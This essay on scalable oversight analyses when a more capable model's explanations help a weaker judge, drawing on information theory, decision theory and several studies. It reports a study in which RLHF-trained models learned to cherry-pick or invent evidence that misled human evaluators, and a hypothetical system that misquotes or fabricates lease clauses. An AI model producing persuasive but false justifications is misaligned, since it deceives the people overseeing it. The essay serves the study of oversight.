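# What Explanations Can Add When a Weaker Judge Oversees a More Capable AI

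## The setting: a weaker judge, a stronger model and the value of an explanation

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In much of this research, a judge, who may be a person or a small AI model, sees a question and a more capable model's answer. The judge does not know whether the answer is right and could not easily work it out alone. Often the model also gives an explanation, which can be anything that supports the answer, such as an argument, a record of its reasoning, a citation or a proof. The judge then accepts or rejects the answer.

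Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask how people should decide whether to accept a claim when they could never have produced the argument for it. They point out that reading the argument is not enough, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can read much like one for a right answer.

### Where judges face this choice

Developers face this problem when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Each rating is a small decision to accept or reject an output, so the raters' mistakes end up in the finished system. Some developers use an AI system's ratings instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels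 are expensive and machine labels can be brittle. Its experiments compare three ways for a weak judge to label a stronger model's answer: from the answer alone, after one model has argued for it, or after two models have debated it.

Software teams face the same choice every day. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague reviews before they are merged, and AI systems now write many of these. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company under a mandate to double its output. As the AI-written share of pull requests rose to about 90%, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, as did approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues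 (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Of the 322 who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. These are self-reports from a single firm. Still, a reviewer who no longer reads every line has to get confidence in the details from somewhere else, and the author's own account of the change is an obvious source.

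A mathematical proof is about as full an explanation as anyone can give, but even experts can stay uncertain for a while about whether one is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but came to believe it was wrong after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

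An AI system can also advise a person who makes the decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the worked example of a physician who looks at a chest radiograph and an AI system's risk score, then decides whether to order a biopsy. If the physician acts on a high score that is wrong, the patient undergoes an unnecessary invasive procedure.

### What counts as an explanation

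Earlier research on explaining machine-learning models focused on how a model used its inputs. Guo and colleagues list the usual forms of explanation: scores for how much each feature mattered, simple rules, similar past cases, cases that would have led to a different prediction, and summaries of the computations inside a network. Language models can also explain their answers in prose. They can write a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, or a justification after the answer is settled. They can also quote a source, or produce a program or a formal proof that a computer can run.

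One answer can come with several of these. In August 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated results on ten long-open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* supplies each result with a manuscript that people prepared with the model's help, a model's narration of its thinking, and a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the certificates leave no step unproven. A mathematician who wants to know whether a result is true can do quite different things with these materials. She can read the manuscript critically, which may take weeks. The narration may show her where an idea came from. The certificate she can simply run, and after that she mainly has to satisfy herself that the formal statement means the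 same as the claim in English. (Zhang and colleagues raise that caveat about a method that translates informal proofs into formal ones.)

### Plausible, faithful and checkable

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives these standard definitions and argues that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. An explanation is checkable, or verifiable, if the judge can use it to establish whether the answer is right with less work than solving the problem from scratch.

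Language models often give explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In experiments reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), researchers put a hint at the answer into the prompt, and models frequently relied on the hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Other work in the review found that models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. However, chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model can't do the task without them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the tendency towards plausible explanations to how developers train models, and adds that most evaluations also assess plausibility. Outsiders have little evidence of how faithful a model's explanations are. As of late 2026, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set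 of faithfulness tests, though Anthropic and OpenAI each report some.

Even if a developer fixed all this and every chain of thought perfectly recorded how the model reached its answer, the judge would still have to decide whether that was a good way to reach it. A model can accurately record a process that leads to a wrong answer, and an unfaithful explanation can support a right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) observes that people often solve a problem by intuition and work out the justification later. Such a justification is unfaithful, but anyone who can check it learns that the answer is right. Over many cases, faithful explanations can teach a judge where a model tends to fail, and engineers can use them to find faults. For a single decision, though, Fok and Weld argue that checkability matters more than faithfulness.

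Fok and Weld give the example of an AI system that reports a way through a maze and marks the route. A person can trace the route in a few seconds without judging the system's reliability. Tracing it can confirm that the maze has a solution but not that it has none, because a marked route that runs through a wall does not rule out other routes. The value of a marked route also depends on the question. Fok and Weld conjecture that marking a route to one exit will not help much if the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, since the person would have to find the other two routes to compare them.

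Fok and Weld also survey 29 experimental results. In five of these, by their classification, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 showed similar gains, but in those experiments people did as well with only the system's recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves after the results were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Guo and colleagues cite a broader meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations. It supports part of this pattern, since explanations in general did not significantly improve the decisions.

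### What an explanation is worth

Decision theory measures a signal by how much better a judge can do with it. The value of information is

VoI = Σᵥ P(v) · maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where v is what the judge observes, P(v) is how often the judge observes it, a is the action (accept or reject), s is the truth (the answer is right or wrong), u(a, s) is the payoff, and E stands for the average. The term before the minus sign is the payoff of a judge who picks the best action after each observation. The term after it is the payoff of a judge who has to pick one action for every case. Guo and colleagues use this formula to evaluate explanations.

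A judge who already knows something should care about a new signal's marginal value, which Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define as the value of the old and new signals together minus the value of the old one. An excellent diagnostic system can have almost no marginal value for a doctor who has already read the same test results. For an ideal judge, neither the value nor the marginal value of a signal can be negative, because the judge can always ignore the signal. But Amin and colleagues show that a doctor can decide worse with the system's advice than without it if she treats the advice as independent evidence when it draws on the same tests as her own judgment.

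Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and the judge gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 2 for accepting a wrong one and gets 0 for rejecting. The judge should accept whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. A judge who knows only that the model is right 70% of the time should therefore accept everything, which gives an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.10 points per answer. A judge who always knew the truth would accept only the right answers and average 0.70, so an explanation can add at most 0.60 points per answer.

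Now the model adds explanations. They look convincing to the judge for 80% of the right answers and for 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

| | Explanation looks convincing | Explanation does not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Chance of being right | 86% | 40% | 70% |

The judge should accept the 65 answers with convincing explanations and reject the other 35. That earns (56 − 2 × 9) / 100 = 0.38 per answer. Without explanations the judge earned 0.10, so the explanations are worth 0.28.

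All of that value comes from explanations looking convincing more often for right answers (80%) than for wrong ones (30%). If both figures were 80%, the chance of being right would stay at 70% whatever the judge saw, and the explanations would be worth nothing, no matter how well the model wrote them. A very small difference is worthless too. At 80% and 77%, an answer with an unconvincing explanation still has a 67% chance of being right, just above the threshold, so the judge accepts it anyway and the explanations never change a decision.

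What must be true of the model, the judge and the explanation for a difference like 80 versus 30 to exist and to last?

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal judge if the model computes it only from what the judge already has. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Any value an explanation adds must come from another source, such as facts that only the model has, or computation that the judge cannot carry out but can check.

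Experiments have found judges on both sides of the line. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI judges questions about images, each with a fixed answer, and varied only the explanation. With no explanation, the judges on average accepted 77% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. With a plain justification, they accepted 87% and 70%. The justifications made the judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. With the payoffs and the 70% accuracy of the example above, a judge with either pair of acceptance rates earns about 0.19 per answer, so the explanations did not increase its earnings. Deliberate persuasion techniques misled the judges no more than plain justifications did. One small model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote all the answers and explanations in the main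 test, and several of the judges were better than it at such questions, so the judge was not always weaker than the model it judged. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more accepting of wrong answers in that test.

People working on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, did much better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw only an AI system's prediction agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. For participants who also read a language model's explanation, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Both rates rose, as they should if explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Perhaps this is because readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question's wording. If so, the result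 is hard to reconcile with Fok and Weld's table, which classes written rationales for a logical-reasoning task as uncheckable.

Whether a gap lasts depends partly on what the developer trains the model to do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with a standard RLHF procedure and had people judge outputs from before and after. Given three minutes for each question about a long passage, the evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it, while the models became hardly any more accurate. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence because the training rewarded approval, although nobody had trained them to deceive. The models are now old and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. In the running example,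 though, a rise of 24 points would turn the 30% into 54% and cut the worth of the explanations from 0.28 to about 0.14, and a second rise of the same size would leave them worth nothing.

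## Why an explanation built from what the judge already has adds nothing

The claim that an ideal judge gains nothing from an explanation computed only from her own information assumes that she has the same inputs as the explainer, extracts all the relevant information from them, and knows the relevant probabilities.

Shared inputs means the model produces the explanation using only the question and the answer, both of which the judge can see. Full extraction means the judge can work out, without effort, everything that follows from the question and the answer. Known odds means the judge knows how likely the answer is to be right for every question and answer she might see.

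An explanation can carry real information and still be useless to such a judge. Suppose an AI system looks at a patient's blood test and reports an infection. Half of these patients have a high reading, and 90% of them are infected. The other half have a low reading, and 40% of them are infected. The system adds a sentence of explanation, which mentions a high reading for 90% of the patients who have one and, by mistake, for 20% of those who don't. The chance that the system's report is right is then:

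| | Explanation mentions a high reading | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor sees a high reading | 90% | 90% |
| Doctor sees a low reading | 40% | 40% |
| Doctor cannot see the reading | 81% | 46% |

A doctor who cannot see the reading should use the explanation, since it moves her estimate from 65% to either 81% or 46%. If she can see the reading, she should ignore the explanation, because it only repeats the reading with some errors added.

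The explanations in the earlier 70% example had value for the same reason. That judge knew only how often the model was right and did not use the question itself.

### Two proofs

One proof counts information in bits. Write S for whether the answer is right, X for everything the judge has before the explanation (here, the question and the answer) and Z for the explanation. The judge's uncertainty about S is its entropy, H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s). This is 1 bit when right and wrong are equally likely and 0 when the judge is certain. The mutual information I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X) is the average drop in uncertainty when the judge learns X. The conditional mutual information I(S; Z | X) = H(S | X) − H(S | X, Z) is the further drop when she learns Z as well. Adding the two gives the chain rule:

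I(S; X, Z) = I(S; X) + I(S; Z | X)

Under shared inputs, the model produces Z from X, perhaps with some randomness, as when a language model samples its words. For a given X, any particular explanation is therefore equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so P(z | x, s) = P(z | x). Bayes' rule then gives

P(s | x, z) = P(s | x) · P(z | x, s) / P(z | x) = P(s | x)

Reading the explanation doesn't change what the judge believes, so the last term of the chain rule is zero and I(S; X, Z) = I(S; X).

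The chain rule also gives I(S; X, Z) = I(S; Z) + I(S; X | Z). Since mutual information is never negative, I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X). This is the data-processing inequality. Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

The other proof uses payoffs instead of logarithms. Suppose the judge has the best possible policy for acting on the question, the answer and the explanation, and then someone takes the explanation away. She knows how the model turns X into an explanation, so she can generate one herself by the same process, including any randomness, and follow her old policy. Given X, her explanation has the same distribution as the model's, and neither depends on whether the answer is right. Her average payoff is therefore the same as before, so she can do at least as well without the model's explanation as with it. She cannot do better without it, because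 a judge who has an explanation can always ignore it. The marginal value of the explanation is therefore zero.

A signal that anyone could produce from X in this way, possibly with added noise, is a garbling of X. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem if and only if the other is a garbling of it. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) gives a version of the payoff proof that doesn't use probabilities or averages. It needs only the fact that a decision maker with the original signal can add the noise herself and then do anything she could have done with the noisier signal.

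Both proofs hold whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Even when a chain of thought comes first, the model derives both the reasoning and the answer from the question and chance.

### When the answer is redundant too

Guo and colleagues prove the result for AI systems that advise people. Their Proposition 1 covers any explanation that is a fixed function of the system's inputs and its prediction:

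R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

Here R is the average payoff of an agent who knows all the odds and always picks the best action. The proof uses Blackwell's theorem in both directions. An agent can get from the smaller signal to the larger by computing the explanation, and from the larger to the smaller by deleting it. Their Corollary 1 goes further. If the judge has all the inputs that the system used, the prediction is redundant as well:

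R(inputs, prediction) = R(inputs)

Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who gives people such explanations is assuming that people fall short of the ideal agent.

The result also puts the same ceiling on what every explanation can achieve. An agent with the inputs alone does as well as anyone can, so no explanation can help a person gain more than the value of the information in the inputs. In Guo and colleagues' chest-radiograph example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. They estimate the ceiling at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what an agent without the inputs scores. They also tested four kinds of explanation on their own, and each was worth much less than the ceiling, so a doctor who read only the explanations would miss most of the useful information in the radiograph.

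To make this estimate, they had to group similar radiographs, because every radiograph is unique and an agent who had seen each one once could memorise the outcomes and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues point out that this grouping can mislead experimenters. If people see only the grouped version while the system explains the originals, the explanation can tell them something new, because they no longer have the same inputs as the system. A judge who reads a summary of a document that the model has read in full is in the same position.

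### A mathematics question

Suppose we ask a model whether 8,051 is prime, and it answers that it is not. The question alone determines whether that is right, so an ideal judge is certain before she reads the answer or the explanation. In the notation above, H(S | X) = 0. The same holds for hard problems. The statements of the ten open problems in OpenAI's August 2026 release already determined the answers, so an ideal judge would have needed neither the manuscripts nor the certificates.

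Now suppose the judge is a person with only a minute, and the model's explanation is that 8,051 = 83 × 97. She can do the multiplication and accept the answer. Finding the factors herself by trying each prime in turn would take 23 divisions. The explanation therefore helps her a lot, even though it adds nothing for the ideal judge.

Corollary 1 covers the answer as well, so an ideal judge would never have a reason to ask the model a mathematics question. A judge who satisfies full extraction and known odds is at least as capable as the model on the question at hand. Scalable oversight is about judges who are less capable than the model, so we learn little about them directly from the theorem. The theorem is more useful when the question leaves real uncertainty, as a radiograph does. However capable the model is and however long its commentary, an explanation computed only from the image cannot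 give the doctor more information than an ideal reader would get from the image.

### What the judge cannot perceive

The same reasoning applies to the judge's own reading, which is a further step of processing between the explanation and the verdict. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, defines an agent's percept P(i) as whatever the agent takes in from an input i. Two inputs are equivalent for an agent if they produce the same percept. Mahran assumes that everything an agent does depends on the input only through the percept. His Lemma 4 is that anything an agent computes from its percepts must be the same for equivalent inputs, because if P(i) = P(j), then g(P(i)) = g(P(j)) for any function g.

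Anyone can check that proof, so the preprint's standing matters little. A critic might question the assumption, which rules out an agent that remembers earlier inputs. The assumption handles randomness by counting the random seed as part of the input.

Suppose a reviewer skims a 40-page proof and skips page 31. One version of the proof is correct, and another differs only in a reversed inequality on that page. Both give her the same percept, so she must accept both or reject both, and one verdict will be wrong. If the two versions are equally common, she is right about them half the time, however carefully she thinks about the pages she did read. Her verdict depends only on her percept, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot carry more information about correctness than the percept does. An explanation can help her only through differences she notices.

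Noticing a difference between two inputs may still not be enough to judge them correctly. Anyone can see that 8,051 and 8,053 are different numbers, but finding out that 8,053 is prime takes some work. Mahran therefore treats the ability to tell inputs apart as necessary for competence but not sufficient. He also lets the analyst decide what counts as part of the agent. For example, a reviewer and a proof-checking program can count as one judge, which can tell apart manuscripts that the reviewer alone cannot.

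### Judges who cannot compute everything

A judge with limited time or skill cannot extract all the information in what it has. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the set of prediction rules an observer can use, called the predictive family. The uncertainty about S is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family can achieve, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the rule gave to what actually happened. The usable information in X is how much this uncertainty falls when the rules may also use X. It equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible rule, but with a smaller family, processing X can increase the usable information.

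A model is given a list of four-digit numbers, half of them primes and half products of two large primes, and claims that each one is not prime. Half its claims are right, so the correctness of a claim carries exactly 1 bit. An ideal judge gets the whole bit from the number itself. A judge whose predictive family contains only rules that carry out a single multiplication gets almost nothing, because one multiplication is unlikely to use the right factors. When the model attaches two factors to each claim, genuine ones where they exist and invented ones where they don't, the limited judge can get the whole bit with one multiplication.

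Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, rejects that description, arguing that processing only makes existing information more usable and so doesn't violate the inequality. The disagreement is mostly about which quantity to call information. Ordinary information about correctness stays at 1 bit throughout the example, while usable information rises from about 0 to 1 bit. A judge who has to decide should care about usable information, but it is hard to measure for people because nobody can write down every rule a human reviewer can apply.

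The payoff proof requires a judge who loses the model's explanation to write one herself. Limited computation matters at this step, because a judge who cannot factor 8,051 cannot write an explanation that gives its factors. Van Rooyen works out which other limits on a decision maker leave the inequality intact. If she may use only some policies, the inequality still holds as long as, for every policy she may use after the noisier signal, she may also use the policy "add the noise, then do the same" after the original signal.

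Any restriction on how her actions relate to the truth passes this test, because that relation is the same whether she adds the noise or receives it. One example is equalised odds, a fairness rule under which actions must not depend on a protected attribute such as gender once the truth is given. Another is a requirement that estimates be right on average. A judge who must obey either rule, but is otherwise ideal, still gains nothing from an explanation built from what she already has.

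Such rules can change how useful a signal is, even though the inequality holds. Suppose a lender assesses applicants from two equally large groups, and half of each group will repay. The lender receives one of two signals about who will repay. The first is correct 90% of the time for both groups. The second is always correct for one group and correct 80% of the time for the other. A lender who follows either signal makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Under equalised odds, the lender can still follow the first signal but has to ignore the second, since any response to it would treat equally creditworthy people in the two groups differently. The error rate with the second signal then rises to 50%.

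Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work. Unlike fairness rules, these limits restrict how the judge arrives at an action, so she may be unable to do the processing herself.

### Judges who do not know the odds

Even when the odds are known, an explanation can leave the judge worse off if she misreads the evidence. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives examples of this. In a version with a judge, accepting a right answer earns 20, accepting a wrong one loses 30, and rejecting earns nothing. She should accept if the chance of being right is above 60%, and she starts at 50%. The explanation either shows that the answer is wrong or raises the chance that it is right to about 56%. A judge who updates correctly rejects in both cases and earns 0. Suppose another judge overreacts and reads the 56% as 62.5%. She accepts and loses about 1.9 on average. This happens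 in eight cases out of nine, so she loses about 1.7 on average overall. Without an explanation, she would have rejected and earned 0.

A judge who underreacts to information never does worse with it than with none, but she can do worse with more of it than with less. Suppose she starts at 50% and moves her estimate only half as far as she should. Two thirds of answers come with a good explanation, and 75% of those answers are right. Answers without one are always wrong. When she sees a good explanation, she puts the chance that the answer is right at 62.5%, accepts, and earns 5 on average. Now the model splits the good explanations into two equally common grades, whose answers are right 62.5% and 87.5% of the time. She reads these as 56% and 69%, accepts only the better grade, and earns 4.6. A judge who updates correctly earns 5 either way. The single grade is a garbling of the two grades,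 yet the underreacting judge does better with it.

Whitmeyer proves that this problem is general. Among rules that produce either the correct belief or a consistent distortion of it, only Bayes' rule guarantees both that more information never hurts and that there is always some decision in which it helps. With two possible states, such as right and wrong, some other rules also ensure that more information never hurts, but a judge who follows them sometimes cannot benefit from it in any decision.

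A judge can also update correctly and still lack a relevant fact. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure information by how much a signal improves the predictions of an agent with given beliefs, scored against what happens. They construct a case in which processing the signal helps. A random count Y follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for the number of events in a fixed period. The processing subtracts the true mean from Y to give Z. An outcome then occurs with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Z)), so it is likely when Y is above the mean and unlikely when Y is below it. The agent knows all of this except the mean.

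Suppose the true mean is 10, the count Y is 12, and the agent initially thinks means of 10 and 14 are equally likely. The event has an 88% chance if the mean is 10 and a 12% chance if it is 14. A count of 12 is about as likely under either mean, so the agent puts the event at 49%. An agent who receives Z = 2 instead gives the correct figure of 88%, even though Z is a function of Y and the two are equally informative to anyone who knows the mean.

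The processing helps because whoever did it knew the mean. An agent who receives both numbers can recover the mean by subtracting, 12 − 2 = 10, and use it for every later count. The explanation is a function of the shared input, but the agent learns something new from the choice of function.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, find a similar effect in classifiers that learn from examples. Their Theorem 1 is the familiar result that an optimal classifier, which knows the true distribution, gains nothing from processing its input. They then study a classifier that has to estimate the centres of two classes from N labelled examples of each. The inputs have d dimensions, and S (now the separation of the classes, not correctness) measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise. The error rate is approximately

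Q( √S / √( (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²) + 1 ) )

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The processing projects the inputs onto fewer dimensions in a way that preserves the difference between the classes, and so replaces d in the formula with a smaller number. Theorem 5 is that this always lowers the approximate error, for any finite N.

With S = 4, 100 examples of each class and 10,000 dimensions, the formula gives an error rate of 29%. Projecting down to 1,000 dimensions cuts it to 9%. An optimal classifier would have an error rate of 2.3% with or without the projection. As N grows, the learned classifier approaches the optimal one and the benefit of processing disappears. Turgeman and Tirer show that the projection can be learned from unlabelled data, in which case it contains information from those data about the direction in which the classes differ.

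Pimentel and Cotterell likewise prove that, with unlimited data, the information their agent gets from a signal converges to the true mutual information if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. The data-processing inequality then holds again in the limit. If the truth is not among them, the agent's information converges to the usable information of Xu and colleagues, and processing may keep helping no matter how much data the agent sees.

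A language model's explanation resembles the subtracted mean. It is a function of the question, but the model learned that function from a huge amount of text that the judge has not read. If we treat the model as a fixed function, the known odds condition fails, because the judge lacks the knowledge from training that would let it predict what the model writes. If we treat the training data as an input, the shared inputs condition fails, because the model had that data and the judge did not. The judge can gain the same amount from the explanation either way.

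## Private knowledge, extra computation, and the gap between producing and checking

A stronger model can give a useful explanation because it knows something the judge does not, or because it can work out something the judge cannot. Private knowledge is missing from the judge's inputs, so even an ideal judge can gain from it. Extra computation helps real judges because they cannot extract everything from the inputs they share with the model, but it adds nothing for an ideal judge, which can.

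### Facts the judge has not seen

Private knowledge is anything the model has and the judge lacks. It can come from the model's training text, from a document the model retrieved while answering, or from a tool it ran, such as a search engine or a calculator. Write W for this private material. The model now produces the explanation Z from X and W together, so the equation P(z | x, s) = P(z | x), on which the earlier proof rested, no longer holds. The data-processing inequality still sets a ceiling:

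I(S; Z | X) ≤ I(S; W | X)

The explanation can carry at most as much information about correctness as the private material itself.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether she may end her lease early. The system has read the 40-page lease, and she has not. It answers yes and quotes clause 14.2, which lets either side end the lease with 60 days' notice. The system gives 100 tenants answers like this, each quoting a clause, and 70 of the answers are right. In those 70 cases, the clause is in the lease and means what the system says it means. In 24 of the other cases, the system misquoted the clause or made it up. In the remaining 6, the clause is real, but an amendment elsewhere in the lease cancels it.

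A tenant who cannot get hold of the lease learns nothing from the quotation, because the wrong answers come with equally convincing ones. Under the scoring from the earlier example, where accepting a right answer gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 2, her best policy is to accept every answer, which scores 0.10 on average. An ideal judge without the lease could do no better. A tenant who can check clause 14.2 rejects the 24 misquotations and accepts the other 76 answers, averaging (70 − 2 × 6) / 100 = 0.58. Her uncertainty about the answer falls from 0.88 bits to 0.30 on average. To catch the last 6 wrong answers, she would have to read all 40 pages, since the amendment could be on any of them.

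Once the judge has the lease open, its contents are no longer private, and the system has only saved her the search. So the model's private knowledge becomes evidence for her only if she can access the source herself. She can open a retrieved document, or rerun a calculation if she has the same tool. Knowledge from training is harder to confirm, because a language model usually cannot identify the text from which it learned a fact. The judge then has to find an independent source or trust the model.

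### Work the judge can check but not do

A model that supplies the factors of 8,051 uses no private knowledge and only saves the judge work. For a 40-digit number with two 20-digit factors, a person can check the factors by multiplying them, which takes about 400 single-digit multiplications, but finding them by trying each prime in turn could take 2 × 10¹⁸ divisions. Faster methods let a computer factor a 40-digit number easily, but as numbers get longer, every known method for ordinary computers slows down far more than multiplication does. The judge also doesn't need to know how the model found the factors or how often it makes mistakes. Computer scientists call such checkable evidence a certificate.

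### Two senses of the generator–verifier gap

People use "generator–verifier gap" in two senses. When it describes a task, it means how much more work it takes to find a right answer than to check one. This gap depends on the best method anyone knows. For example, a person who notices that 8,051 = 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) and hardly needs the model.

Researchers can also discover that a well-known gap is smaller than they thought. The standard example of a large gap is satisfiability, the problem of finding values of true and false that make a logical formula true. Checking proposed values takes only one pass through the formula. The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that the time needed to find such values grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced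 a disproof of this hypothesis on 26 October 2026. If correct, the disproof narrows the gap, but it does not show that finding the values is as easy as checking them.

A model's generator–verifier gap is the measured difference between how well it solves problems and how well it judges proposed solutions. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) compared three abilities: generation (producing an answer), discrimination (telling good answers from bad) and critique (pointing out in words what is wrong). A model that can only discriminate gives a judge a verdict to trust, whereas a critique directs her to a particular sentence she can examine. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts, such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, though critics can also invent problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs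 were harder to critique, so we can't tell from this whether oversight gets easier or harder as models grow.

Subtracting a model's score at solving problems from its score at checking answers is not a very meaningful measure of the gap, because guessing gets about half of right-or-wrong verdicts correct on a balanced set but solves almost no hard puzzles. A better baseline is a judge that can check only by solving the problem itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3 Flash judged answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a set of 120 grid puzzles. Alone, Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and Pro solved 62.5%. If Flash judged by solving each puzzle and comparing answers, and if the two models' successes were independent and their wrong answers never coincided, about 8 of every 100 answers from Pro would match, all of them right. Of the other 92, about 55 would also be right.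 That is 59%, close to the 62.5% that Flash could have assumed at the start. Any accuracy beyond this baseline reflects a real ability to check. Even so, the critic's generator–verifier gap did not predict which pairs of models benefited from debate in those experiments.

### Certificates that work in one direction

A program that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is right for 397 years in every 400. One test on 2100, which is not a leap year, is enough to expose the error, but no single test could show that a leap-year program is correct. A reviewer who tested this program on every year from 1901 to 2099 would find no errors.

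The lease has the same asymmetry. Quoting one clause can show that the tenant has a right to leave early, but a quotation that short can't show that no other clause takes the right away. In general, a model can show that something exists by producing it, but to show that nothing of a certain kind exists, it usually has to account for every possibility.

There are exceptions, and finding one can take a mathematical discovery. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate, which lets a judge confirm that the number has no factors other than 1 and itself without searching for them. For 8,053, the certificate is the number 2 together with the factorisation 8,052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The judge checks that 2 to the power 8,052 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,053. She then divides 8,052 by each of its prime factors, raises 2 to the power of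 each result, and checks that none of these powers leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,053. The remainders are 8,052, 3,497, 2,180 and 6,694. Only a prime can pass all these checks. For a number this small, trying the 24 possible prime divisors is less work, but for a number with hundreds of digits trial division is impractical, while a computer can check the certificate almost instantly.

Where the judge has no such certificate, she has to ask how hard anyone has looked for a flaw. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and a search finds a flaw in 60% of the wrong ones and in none of the right ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises from 70% to

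0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 85%

If the search finds flaws in only 5% of wrong answers, a clean result raises the chance to just 71%.

### Searching for errors before an expert reads the proof

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, automate this kind of search for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. They want to spare experts from reading wrong proofs, since AI systems can now produce far more of them than experts have time to read. They call verification "one-sided" when it aims to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of the right ones, for example 5%. Right proofs of hard problems are rare, so losing one is worse than reading a few extra wrong ones.

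Their system, OSVerify, splits a proof in two and then splits each half again, which gives up to seven pieces, counting the whole proof and the halves. For each piece, a model sees the complete proof and lists possible errors in that piece. For each proposed error, OSVerify then asks a model 16 times whether it is not a real error, a minor error, or an error serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one proposed error receives. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

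The design relies on a generator–verifier gap within checking itself. Finding an error requires searching the whole proof, but confirming a proposed error requires examining only one point. Nie and colleagues measured this gap with OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-120b on attempts at the research-level First Proof problems. When the model judged whole proofs, it ranked a wrong proof as more doubtful than a right one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors, it ranked a serious error above a non-serious one 90% of the time.

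The main comparison is with voting, in which the same model judges the whole proof 16 times and the system counts the votes to reject. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120b on the First Proof attempts, with a 5% limit on wrongly rejected proofs. The last column applies Nie and colleagues' formula for the expert's workload, 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)), where r is the share of wrong proofs rejected, f is the share of right proofs rejected, and p is the share of all proofs that are right, assumed to be 10%.

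| Filter | Wrong proofs rejected | Expert reviews per right proof kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 7.1 |
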